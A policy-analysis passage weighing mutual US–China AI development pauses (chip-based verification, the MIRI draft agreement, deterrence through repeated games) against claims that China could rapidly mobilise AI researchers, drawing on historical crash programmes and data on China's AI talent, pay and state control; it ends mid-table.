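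Until enough inference-only chips were available, governments would have to register existing chips and check that nobody was training on them. They would then phase out the old chips. Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen would allow "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared projects.

This plan assumes, without arguing the point, that the rival is willing to stop. Holliday told Nautilus that the paper considers a case in which both countries want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing. The paper argues at length that a violation would be discovered in time. It grants that China could assemble extra researchers in weeks, but argues that they would not quickly produce frontier capability because they would have no chips to train on. It also assumes that both governments have already weighed the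 danger against the risk of falling behind and decided in favour of a pause.

The plan uses the same chokepoints as Amodei's export controls but applies them to both countries. Controls aimed only at China may weaken those chokepoints. Fithian thinks China has come closest to making every part of a chip at home because America and its allies shut it out of parts of the supply chain, though he says it is still some way off. If it succeeded, foreign suppliers could no longer help to enforce a pause there. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes letting chipmaking equipment go only to countries likely to comply with a future verification system, to prevent this. Controls on finished chips have a more mixed effect, because they leave Chinese companies short of compute now but give them a reason to buy Chinese chips later.

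### Installed chips and better algorithms

The world already has a great many chips that can train AI models, but Fithian argues that anyone cheating on a slowdown would need an enormous number of them. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Training a much more capable model would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, according to the Mint article, and the cheater would have to convince the world throughout that they were doing something else. Fithian also says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

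He also expects inspectors to find most chips through paperwork, since businesses record such expensive equipment to claim tax relief. This is a good reason to expect an accurate count of chips that American companies own, but a weaker one where a government wants to hide chips, because it controls the tax records. Inspectors would then have to rely on manufacturers' sales records, which would miss smuggled chips and might miss those China made itself. The authors accept that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census, and Fithian says the tools for checking what chips are doing still need work.

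More efficient training is a harder problem because it reduces the number of chips a cheat would need. Suppose a model like Astra takes 100,000 chips to train today. If training methods become 30% more efficient each year, the same run will need about 7,000 chips after ten years. If efficiency doubles every year, it will need about 100, which would fit in an ordinary building. A pause would slow these improvements by depriving researchers of large experiments, but it would not end them. Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen say only that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast efficiency improves. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that tracking chips from the factory and restricting their transfer would still work as the threshold fell. That would help with new chips, but not with old ones the census missed.

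The plan also does nothing about models that exist before it starts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues more generally that if developers have already trained a dangerous system, governments need to control inference, and restrictions on training matter less. Amodei's fear of a swarm that takes over the internet within a year partly concerns such systems. Chips that run only approved models could help, but only after they replace the chips in use today.

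### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, has proposed a stricter mutual pause. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited AI development until it could continue safely, however long that took.

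The MIRI draft limits the total number of operations in a training run. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. New models would therefore be allowed only well below the frontier, whereas a hardwired pause would leave the frontier where it is. Anyone who owns more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to put them under monitoring. The draft treats smaller sets of chips as a minor risk because 16 H100s at typical efficiency would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

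It also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect, such as work on training with much less compute. This directly addresses the efficiency problem, and it gives more weight to the mobilisation argument's claim about people than the hardwired pause does. If enough good researchers can make up for missing chips, an agreement has to cover their research as well as their hardware. But inspectors would find it much harder to establish that a few hundred mathematicians were not working on training methods than to count chips.

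The enforcement terms also go further. If a country breaks the rules or builds superintelligence outside the agreement, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its projects, seize its chips or, in the extreme, use military force against its data centres. MIRI's researchers thus think the other side could respond, and they reject even more firmly the claim that coming second is worse than the danger, because they believe superintelligence built too early could kill everyone. Threats of force would be most credible against small countries, but threatening China or the United States would risk a war between nuclear powers. The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

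### Getting rivals to sign and keep their word

Holliday also thinks political will may be the hardest part of a hardwired pause. He expects it to depend on how much disruption AI causes, and says that attacks that crippled critical infrastructure could quickly change what governments consider reasonable. That is plausible, but it means governments may not adopt the plan until after a disaster, and they could also respond to such attacks by building stronger AI for defence.

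Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen expect that once both sides have signed, they will be in a repeated game, in which cheating brings a gain now and losses later. The earlier prisoner's dilemma gave each state 3 for a mutual pause, 4 for cheating and 1 for a race. Suppose the game repeats every year, each state races for ever once it catches the other cheating, and each values next year's result at d times this year's. If inspectors take k years to notice, cheating yields less than pausing as long as d^k is greater than 1/3. With detection after one year, a state will keep to the pause even if it cares only a little over a third as much about next year as about this one. With detection after three years, d must exceed 0.69. Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen list impatience in Washington and Beijing, which would lower d, among their caveats.

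This reasoning fails if one successful violation would give a state lasting dominance, because the prospect of a future race would then not deter it from cheating. Anyone who believes that the first country to reach AGI wins for good should therefore put little trust in the repeated game, and will want inspectors to catch a violation before it produces anything. The hardwired pause meets that demand better than most treaties, because a large hidden training run takes months on a great many chips before it yields a model.

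Fithian thinks that if China refused to sign, other countries could still slow it down a lot by withholding equipment, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one. Holliday suggests that the United States could pause alone for a while to interest China in an agreement.

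## How quickly states have assembled large research workforces

Earlier crash programmes became enormous, but they took years to reach full size. Researchers were a small part of their staff, and factories, materials and machines delayed them for longer than recruitment did. The claim that a state can put tens of thousands of people on frontier AI within weeks draws on the reputation of these programmes. The table covers four famous cases and one still under way, China's attempt to copy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for printing chips. The times in brackets run from the decision.

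| Programme | Decision | Workforce | Research staff | First result | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US Army takes charge, August 1942 | 125,310 in June 1944 (22 months) | About 2,000 at Los Alamos, more at other laboratories | Bomb test, July 1945 (35 months) | Plants to make enriched uranium and plutonium |
| Soviet bomb | August 1945 | Under 100 in the main laboratory in early 1944; 330,000 to 460,000 in all by 1950 | Several thousand | Bomb test, August 1949 (4 years) | Uranium ore, plutonium reactor |
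| China's "Two Bombs, One Satellite" | January 1955 for the bomb, 1956 for missiles | No reliable total; about 900 factories, institutes and universities took part | A few hundred when missile work began | Missile flight, November 1960; bomb test, October 1964 (nearly 10 years); satellite, April 1970 | Training, loss of Soviet help, enriched uranium |
| Apollo | May 1961 | NASA and its contractors: 46,500 in 1960, 411,000 in 1965 | No clear count; mostly engineers and production staff | Crewed flight, October 1968; Moon landing, July 1969 (8 years) | Building and testing rockets and spacecraft |
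| China's EUV machine | 2019 | Thousands of engineers by 2025 | More than 3,000 by one count | Prototype, early 2025 (about 6 years); no chips by October 2026 | Mirrors and light source |

### Builders and physicists

The Manhattan Project reached full size fastest. It took 22 months to reach its peak of 125,310 workers, a number that Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, takes from a once-secret staffing report. The project hired much faster than it grew, because workers kept leaving. Wellerstein estimates that it had to replace about 17% of its staff every month. At its peak, that would have meant hiring about 21,000 people a month just to stay the same size. A government at war could therefore find tens of thousands of workers within weeks, even during a severe labour shortage.

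Nearly all of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran factories. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand staff at most, under 2% of the total. Laboratories in Chicago, New York and Berkeley employed thousands more, but researchers probably never made up more than a tenth of the workforce. Over 90% of the money went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium.

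Scientists arrived much more slowly than labourers. The Army could transfer soldiers who had technical training, and in May 1943 it authorised the project to take its first 334 enlisted men. By the time the first bomb fell on Japan, the project had selected over 3,600 scientific and technical men this way, or about 135 a month, according to the official personnel history of the Manhattan District, the Army office in charge. This figure excludes scientists who came through universities and companies, but it shows how slowly one channel ran even when the Army could give orders. According to the same history, physicists, chemists and laboratory technicians were as hard to find as far larger numbers of people with more common skills. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists a shortage of physicists among the problems that managers at Los Alamos were still trying to fix in autumn 1944.

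A small team could form much faster. J. Robert Oppenheimer received his written instructions as director of Los Alamos in a letter of 25 February 1943, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, and the first scientists moved there within about two months. Many had already worked on uranium elsewhere. The American Institute of Physics lists six physicists and chemists on a government subcommittee on uranium formed in June 1940.

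August 1942 is a late starting date. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had decided by the end of 1941 that the chance of a bomb justified an "all out" effort, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's own account. The bomb took more than three and a half years from then. Managers saved time by skipping pilot plants and going straight from the laboratory to full production, but intermittent shutdowns followed, according to Atomic Archive.

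### Following a leader

The Soviet atomic bomb project is closer to the scenario in the mobilisation argument, because the Soviet Union was behind and trying to catch up with a rival. Stalin gave the project top priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Few governments have had more power over labour. Prisoners built many of the plants, and scientists went where the state sent them. Soviet spies had also supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, so the designers knew that it worked and roughly how.

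The Soviet bomb project's workforce became as large as the American one. A CIA estimate from 1950 put it at 330,000 to 460,000, mostly miners and builders, and Wellerstein has seen estimates of about 600,000 for everyone who took part. The Soviet Union knew the bomb's design, but a shortage of uranium at first slowed the work. It had to open mines at home and in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the reactor that made plutonium for the first bomb did not start until June 1948. The Soviet Union tested that bomb four years after Stalin's order, whereas the Americans had needed three years after the Army took charge of their project.

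China started with far fewer trained people. Its leaders decided to build a bomb in January 1955, and in October 1956 they opened a missile institute under Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had returned from the United States a year earlier. The institute's early recruits included 156 new graduates, and Qian himself taught them the basics of missiles. The Soviet Union provided advisers, designs and sample missiles until it withdrew its help in 1960. China flew a copy of a Soviet missile that November, but it did not produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb until January 1964, nine months before its first test. The programme drew in hundreds of factories and institutes and is part of the reason the Chinese state has a reputation for concentrating resources, but it is poor evidence that the state can do so quickly.

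Apollo did not face the Soviet and Chinese handicaps, because it needed no rare ore and the United States already had a large aircraft industry. In 1960 NASA employed about 10,000 people and its contractors 36,500. By 1965 the total was about 411,000, though not all of them worked on Apollo. The workforce reached that size about four years after President Kennedy decided to send astronauts to the Moon, and the first landing came about four years later. Companies had to design, build and test the rockets and spacecraft, and after a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, no American crew flew for more than 20 months.

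### The steps that mobilising covers

Mobilising researchers involves four steps that take very different lengths of time: ordering people to move, vetting them for security clearance and housing them, teaching them the field, and equipping them.

A state can give orders quickly, but people do not always obey them. The Manhattan Project had first claim on job applicants, borrowed electricians from other employers for 90 days, and made war contractors release machinists over their protests. In principle, workers who quit while the project still needed them could not take another job for 60 days. Yet turnover among builders at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, averaged 20% a month. Some of those who left cited illness, poor working conditions or bad housing.

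The time needed to clear and house staff depends largely on how secret the work is. FAS's *Security and the Manhattan Project* explains that the project's leaders handed it to the Army partly because they thought the Army could best keep it secret. The Army then had to vet applicants, many of whom it rejected, and build towns for the rest on remote sites. Secrecy also made it harder to keep staff, because managers could not tell workers why their jobs mattered. Apollo, which was mostly public, could leave its contractors' staff where they already lived and worked.

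Teaching takes days or years, depending on what people already know. The physicists who arrived at Los Alamos in April 1943, many of them among the best in the world, started work after five introductory lectures, while Qian's graduates needed years of teaching. A state that wants tens of thousands of researchers soon runs out of people who already know that much, and the experts who could train the rest are the ones the project can least spare.

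Equipping the researchers took longest in almost every case. Los Alamos had most of its scientists long before it had enough plutonium to test a bomb. More physicists could have improved the bomb's design, but they could not have made the reactors produce plutonium faster.

### China's lithography programme

China's lithography effort has had to deal with all of these steps. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relies mainly on anonymous sources, describes a drive that began in 2019 to recruit chip experts working abroad. The drive offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. The most valuable recruits were Chinese-born former ASML engineers. Reuters' sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers' expertise.

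The secrecy went well beyond ordinary commercial caution. One engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus, and inside the compound he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates the work, keeps teams apart so that none knows what the others are doing. Many of its chip staff sleep on site and are not allowed to go home during the working week. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble machine parts while a camera films each desk. They earn a bonus when they succeed.

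By early 2025 a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wants one by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The main obstacle was the optical system. Zeiss takes months to make each of ASML's mirrors, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. The programme has still moved faster than ASML, which took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial production. China can study a finished machine and buy parts of old ones second-hand.

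Van Gerven (2025), in *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, thinks even "prototype" is generous for China's EUV machine, which had only emitted light. Nothing published since shows that it has done more. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, which appeared after July 2026, found that the machine had not yet exposed a wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are printed, and that the 2028 target had not changed. The article puts the programme's staff at more than 3,000 researchers, though the count may include people working on other chipmaking tools.

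In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to the Russian news report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Around the same time Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, displayed a light source with an output of about 15 watts, while commercial machines need about 500. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company expects to need three to five more years to bring its technology to market. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports that specialists doubt China can build a commercially viable machine within a decade, and that one of them suspects such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington to lift its export controls.

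China has done better with older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that mass production had begun by July 2026. But Tom's Hardware expects only about five machines this year because components from Japan are late, compared with roughly 130 from ASML in a typical year.

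EUV machines are among the most complicated ever made, so China could probably do something easier faster than this programme suggests. The programme is also the only case in the table that involves today's Chinese state, with its current funding and recruitment methods. China spent heavily to attract a small number of people with inside knowledge of the machine, whom its many other engineers could not replace.

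### The Wuhan hospitals

China mobilised large numbers of builders within days in January 2020. Wuhan's authorities decided on 23 January to build Huoshenshan, an emergency hospital for Covid-19 patients, and it admitted its first patients on 4 February. They announced a second, Leishenshan, on 25 January and opened it on 8 February. Tens of thousands of builders worked on the two hospitals, which had about 2,500 beds between them. Jensen Huang was probably referring to these hospitals when he said that the Chinese could build a hospital in a weekend.

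The builders could start at once because most of the preparation was already done. Beijing had put up a similar hospital in about a week during the SARS outbreak of 2003, so designers had a model to adapt. Factories supplied the rooms as prefabricated units. The cranes and lorries were already in the region, and the crews did much the same work as on any other site. The army then sent 1,400 already trained medical staff to Huoshenshan.

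Building work is also easy to divide and check. One crew can lay pipes while another fits out rooms, and a supervisor can see by evening whether they have done it properly. In research, the next experiment often depends on the result of the last one, so managers can't assign all the tasks at the start. New researchers need explanations from colleagues who would otherwise be running experiments, and months may pass before anyone learns that an idea was wrong.

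Some technical work, such as the dismantling of machine parts by Huawei's graduates, can be divided among many people almost like work on a building site. In AI, the closest equivalents are probably writing training examples and building practice environments for models. A large group of new recruits could help with those tasks sooner than with the search for better training methods.

### How far the record applies to AI

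States can move tens of thousands of builders within weeks and a few dozen specialists within a month or two, but none of these programmes assembled tens of thousands of researchers nearly that quickly. If AI followed the same pattern, a surge of researchers would matter much less than it does in the mobilisation argument. In the earlier example of a 24-month lead, the safe pause was 12.5 months if the new researchers started work after one month. If they took 22 months, as long as the Manhattan Project took to reach its peak, the safe pause would be 23 months. If the lead were only six or seven months, the rival would catch up long before the new researchers started work.

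But AI may not follow the historical pattern, in which most of the delay came from building plants and machines that did not yet exist. Data centres already exist, even if other work occupies them, and researchers can use them remotely. Unless the surge is secret, the state does not need to build a town for the researchers or issue them false identity cards. Much of the basic training is also freely available online, unlike training in plutonium chemistry in 1943.

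The response to Covid-19 shows how much difference existing equipment can make. In 2020 thousands of scientists who already had laboratories and the right training switched to the new virus within weeks, mostly without any government order. Moderna, an American company, finalised its vaccine design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and gave the first trial dose about two months later. The trials were much harder to speed up, and testing the vaccine on tens of thousands of people took most of the year, so regulators approved it only in December.

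The choice of cases also limits what the table can show. People remember four of the five programmes because they reached their goal, and failed or abandoned projects would probably look slower. But all four began before computers could do much of the calculation, let alone write code or explain a field to a newcomer, so a similar effort today might be faster. The record is therefore not a reliable guide to how long a surge in AI would take. A few weeks is plausible for people who already train large models and could log in to a new cluster from their current desks. Most other recruits would first have to learn the work, as Qian's graduates did.

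## How many AI researchers China could redirect, and by what means

Roughly 50,000 people in China do AI research, but probably only a few thousand of them have helped train a model at or near the frontier. The state could order many of the 50,000 onto new work within weeks. A surge would most need the few thousand with that training experience, and nearly all of them already work on large models for competing companies.

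### Where elite researchers work

The largest count of top researchers is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They found that 41% of elite AI researchers worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. Three years earlier, the United States had led 46% to 27%.

Ma and Yang's study counts researchers as elite if they had a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (InfoCom, 2026), a Greek summary of the study, reports that Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these authors. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), the career histories came from profiles that researchers fill in themselves on OpenReview,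 the conference's submission site. AI tools processed the data and people checked the results. The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, so the change of method may explain some of the shift towards China, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the unrounded shares, 40.6% and 34.2%, so about 4,170 people in the sample worked in China and 3,520 in the United States. If the authors Ma and Yang did not trace are split the same way, the totals are about 10,400 and 8,800.

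Publishing a paper at NeurIPS does not mean that someone can build a frontier model. Many authors are students or academics who work on other kinds of AI. Peking University and Tsinghua University were the two leading workplaces of NeurIPS authors in 2025, while Google was first in 2022. American companies also keep much of their frontier work secret, so a count of published papers may understate their strength.

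Wider definitions give China a bigger advantage. Digital Science, a research data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) summarises a separate report that puts China's AI research workforce at 52,000 in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. Both figures for China are far below the million that Jensen Huang reportedly gave, which could only be right if it included engineers, sales staff and others who do no research.

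### The 87 who stayed

In a surge, China could also draw on researchers abroad, if they were willing to come home. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) studied a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, of whom 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

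This is consistent with the finding that China has overtaken the United States, because the two studies measure different things. Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same 100 people over time, while Ma and Yang took a new sample of whoever was publishing in 2025. China's share can rise steeply without anyone moving there if enough new researchers start their careers in China and stay. About 74 people in the 2019 sample, or 11%, worked in China, and ten returnees would have raised that share to only 12%.

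The rest of the increase came mostly from younger people. In 2019, 37% of the sampled authors with a first degree from China worked or studied there. The share who stayed to work was 57% by 2022 and 69% by 2025. Ma and Yang attribute the recent increase to more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules.

The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures seem to cover moves over whole careers because, allowing for rounding, they equal the number of people in the sample who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there. News reports have treated them as one year's migration, but they do not show that China lost 1,729 researchers in 2025.

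The first finding matters more for the mobilisation argument, because China would not need to bring anyone home to fill a large programme. It could not count on the Chinese researchers in American laboratories to join one within weeks, since only ten of the 100 moved to China in six years. A few returnees can still make a difference. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot.

### Graduates, engineers and people who have trained frontier models

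In 2020 China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with 500,000 in the United States. Most of these graduates did not specialise in AI, but they are a pool from which a government could select. Chinese laboratories are also used to training newcomers. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that six leading Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, while American laboratories asked for 5.5. Among only the advertisements that give a figure, the Chinese average rises to 3.4 years, compared with 5.5 for the American laboratories. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese companies' engineering posts were for students and recent graduates.

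DeepSeek says it gives recruits its most important tasks from the start, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments*. This partly supports the mobilisation argument, because some graduates may become useful sooner than Qian Xuesen's missile trainees did. But DeepSeek chooses a few people from a very large number of applicants and puts them among experienced colleagues, which a programme that took in 20,000 graduates at once could not do.

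Experienced software engineers could help sooner. In September 2026 DeepSeek advertised about 150 posts, none of them in AI research (梦晨, 2026, *DeepSeek一口气扩招150人！0个AI研究岗*). It mainly wanted people with two to ten years' experience of server software to build the systems on which AI agents train and run. China's internet companies employ many such engineers. If the state moved several thousand of them to AI laboratories, it would fill a shortage, although the engineers would support researchers rather than replace them.

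People who have trained a frontier model are much rarer. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) quotes a recruiter who thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pretraining. Their core teams are small. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Alibaba's Qwen3 had 177 contributors, Meta's Llama 3 had about three times as many, and Google's Gemini 2.5 had over 3,000. The Hoover Institution counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers, over half of whom had never worked or studied outside China. If each of the dozen companies has 200 to 500 people with this experience, China has 2,400 to 6,000 in total.

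Those researchers already work on frontier AI, so moving them into a state project would put them under one management but would not increase the number of people doing that work. The move might help by letting them share methods that their employers now keep from one another, or by ending duplicated training runs. But it could also interrupt the projects they left.

### Staff and pay at the leading laboratories

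Chinese laboratories have far fewer staff than American ones. Qian estimates that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Most of the figures below are outside estimates, and they cover whole companies or product teams, including people who do no research.

| Laboratory | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Under 200 | Outside estimate for 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 300 to 500 | Press estimate, September 2026 |
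| Moonshot | About 300 | Press estimate, September 2026 |
| Zhipu | 883 | Company prospectus, 2025 |
| ByteDance's Doubao team | 2,000 | Outside estimate, reported June 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3,000 | Outside estimate, reported June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Over 5,000 | Outside estimate, reported June 2026 |

The June estimates come from 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek 大徵才 人力將倍增 補齊邁向商業化各項能力*, and the figures for Moonshot and Zhipu come from 凤凰网's *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人* (2026). Moonshot did not add staff even after its Kimi K3 model was very successful, so keeping a small team may be partly a choice.

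On 25 June 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would at least double every department, and advertised 33 kinds of job, including some in building data centres in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). An investor told 凤凰网 that the company was aiming for 1,000 staff by the end of the year. It had under 200 in 2025, so this would be very fast growth, but it would still add only about 800 people in a year, even though DeepSeek is one of the most famous employers in China and has 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in new funding.

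Lower pay in China makes it harder to recruit people from America. Qian estimates that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, but the gap varies widely. According to 世界新聞網's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*, which relays reporting by Rest of World, the Chinese company MiniMax paid staff an average of about 203,000 in 2025, apparently in US dollars. OpenAI's base salaries run from $250,000 to $445,000, before shares. Ginger River's *What China’s AI Talent Market Is Paying For* quotes a recruiter saying that a few new PhDs in China get packages worth $445,000, though most people earn $45,000 to $74,000 in cash.

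Chinese companies can pay far more when they badly want someone. A person familiar with ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its foundation models, told Rest of World that the team would try to beat an offer from OpenAI or Anthropic by 50%. A headhunter quoted in Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* has clients who will match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries. Yet 宋's *陸企加價搶矽谷人才 美AI研究環境仍占優* reports that three Chinese researchers in the United States told Rest of World they would stay even if Chinese companies matched their pay. They cited better working hours and the chance to work on the most advanced models. Beijing could perhaps recruit a few dozen stars with higher pay, but probably not thousands of researchers.

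### What the state can order and what it can pay for

Chinese officials call their government's way of concentrating resources the "whole-nation system". The leadership sets a goal, a ministry or a chosen company divides the work among institutes, universities and firms, and the state pays much of the cost. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, to use a new version of this system for AI. Leaders can announce a goal and name someone to run the project within days, but putting together a working organisation takes much longer.

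The state has the most direct control over its own institutions. According to zhangxinyue, the Chinese Academy of Sciences has 3,453 AI researchers, Tsinghua 2,667 and Peking University 2,123. These three public institutions have about 8,200 in total, five times as many as Tencent and Alibaba combined. Ministries could formally reassign many of them in a week or two, and state laboratories such as Gao Wen's in Shenzhen could organise the work. But most academics have never run a large training job, and they would have to leave their students and existing projects.

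State funds work more slowly, because a company that receives money still has to recruit. A state-backed national AI fund took part in DeepSeek's 2026 funding round, according to Perfil's *DeepSeek planea duplicar el tamaño de todos sus departamentos tras nueva financiación*. Outside investors, including Tencent, were to supply about 30 billion yuan, and founder Liang Wenfeng put in another 20 billion. The fund's money can help DeepSeek hire over a year, but being one of several investors doesn't let the state decide who works there. Local governments also offer returnees housing subsidies and start-up money, which help attract individuals over months or years.

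The national network for pooling computing resources could let researchers in different cities work together without relocating, though most of the relevant staff are already concentrated in a few cities. Wu and colleagues found that 93% of the Chinese job advertisements that gave a location were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. The state could grant access to a shared cluster within days, but while chips are short, it would have to take that capacity from other users.

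Private companies are harder to direct than universities, but the party still has influence over them. Many have party committees, and in 2021 a state body took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with a seat on its board. The government can also threaten a company's business. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. If Beijing asked a dozen companies to lend their best engineers to a national project, they would be unlikely to refuse publicly, and the first engineers could arrive within weeks. But the companies might keep their best staff and send others, and officials without technical knowledge would struggle to notice.

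Beijing can also stop people from leaving the country. By July 2025 the authorities had reportedly restricted travel for some DeepSeek employees, according to Mint's opinion piece *China could yet trump the US in a global scramble*. Bloomberg reported limits on foreign travel by AI staff in 2026. InfoCom describes rules that let China impose exit bans lasting months or years on citizens who break export controls in a way that threatens the country's industrial or technological security.

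A travel ban takes effect almost at once, but it adds nobody to a project. It requires the authorities to know which employees matter, and a list of those people would be useful for starting a mobilisation. A ban could also make recruitment abroad harder, because a researcher in California who is considering going home has to ask whether the government would let them leave again.

### Rival companies, idle chips and other priorities

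The companies a mobilisation would have to unite spend much of their effort competing. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in the past year and that about 30 of them joined Tencent. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the large internet companies over the same period, and annual pay for the most sought-after reached 20 million yuan ($2.8 million). A researcher earning that much would lose most of it if the state moved them to a public laboratory on a public salary, and might not work very hard there.

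Provincial governments also compete. Wu and colleagues suggest that they subsidise local companies hoping to produce a provincial champion, which helps explain why China has several AI centres while most American frontier jobs are in San Francisco. A province that has paid for a champion has little reason to give the company's staff to another province. Central leaders can overrule it, but the negotiations would take too long for a surge of a few weeks.

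The state has also wasted chips. Local governments and investors rushed to build data centres in 2023 and 2024, often with little idea of who would use them. In early 2025 Chinese media reported that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle, while companies training large models were short of compute. Some of the chips were unsuitable for training or spread over too many small sites. A programme with Xi's personal attention would probably do better than dozens of local officials did, but this record gives little reason to expect that the state could suddenly give tens of thousands of people the right equipment.

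Chinese policy has mostly directed people towards applying AI. When Xi called for a whole-nation effort in April 2025, he also told officials to emphasise applications. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Meeting those targets requires engineers in factories, hospitals and government offices, and moving tens of thousands of them to frontier research would set the plan back. An American pause might persuade Beijing to move them anyway, but Beijing would then be reversing its policy, and officials and companies would have to drop work on which their superiors now judge them.

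### Whether China has a central project to build general AI

There is no public evidence that the Chinese state runs a central project to build AGI, but Chinese companies have announced that goal. According to Semafor, DeepSeek linked its plan to double in size to becoming a "driving force" in developing AGI, and Zhipu intends to fund its own attempt through a domestic stock market listing. The national AI fund's investment in DeepSeek is the closest to state backing for such an attempt. But the fund invested alongside private investors in one of several rival companies, and this does not show that the government has adopted DeepSeek's goal or would take over its staff.

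A secret Chinese AI project of a few hundred people could exist without any public evidence, since the lithography programme ran for years before Reuters described it. A secret project that employed much of China's top talent seems less likely, because leading researchers still publish under their own names, change employers for higher pay and release their models for anyone to download.

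## What extra researchers add when chips are limited

If China assembled tens of thousands of researchers, they would still need chips to test their ideas, and China is short of chips. The extra researchers could shorten the American lead quickly if a laboratory can make up for missing chips with more staff. Otherwise, most of them would spend their time waiting to use the chips.

### A production function for research

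Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A common one, applied to AI research, is

R = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r).

R is the pace of research, L is the number of researchers (in the earlier formula, L was the lead in months), and K is the compute they can use. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much researchers count relative to compute, and the exponent r sets how easily one can replace the other.

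Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 2 means that when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use 2% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. When the elasticity is 1, r is 0 and the formula becomes L^a × K^(1 − a).

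In this example, a is 0.5, staff and compute each start at one unit, and staff then increases tenfold with no added chips. The mobilisation argument implies roughly that increase if China has a few thousand people who have trained frontier models and the state adds tens of thousands. The last column shows the safe length of a pause at the new pace, using the earlier formula with a lead of 24 months and one month to mobilise.

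| Elasticity | Pace with ten times the staff | Pace with unlimited staff | Safe pause |
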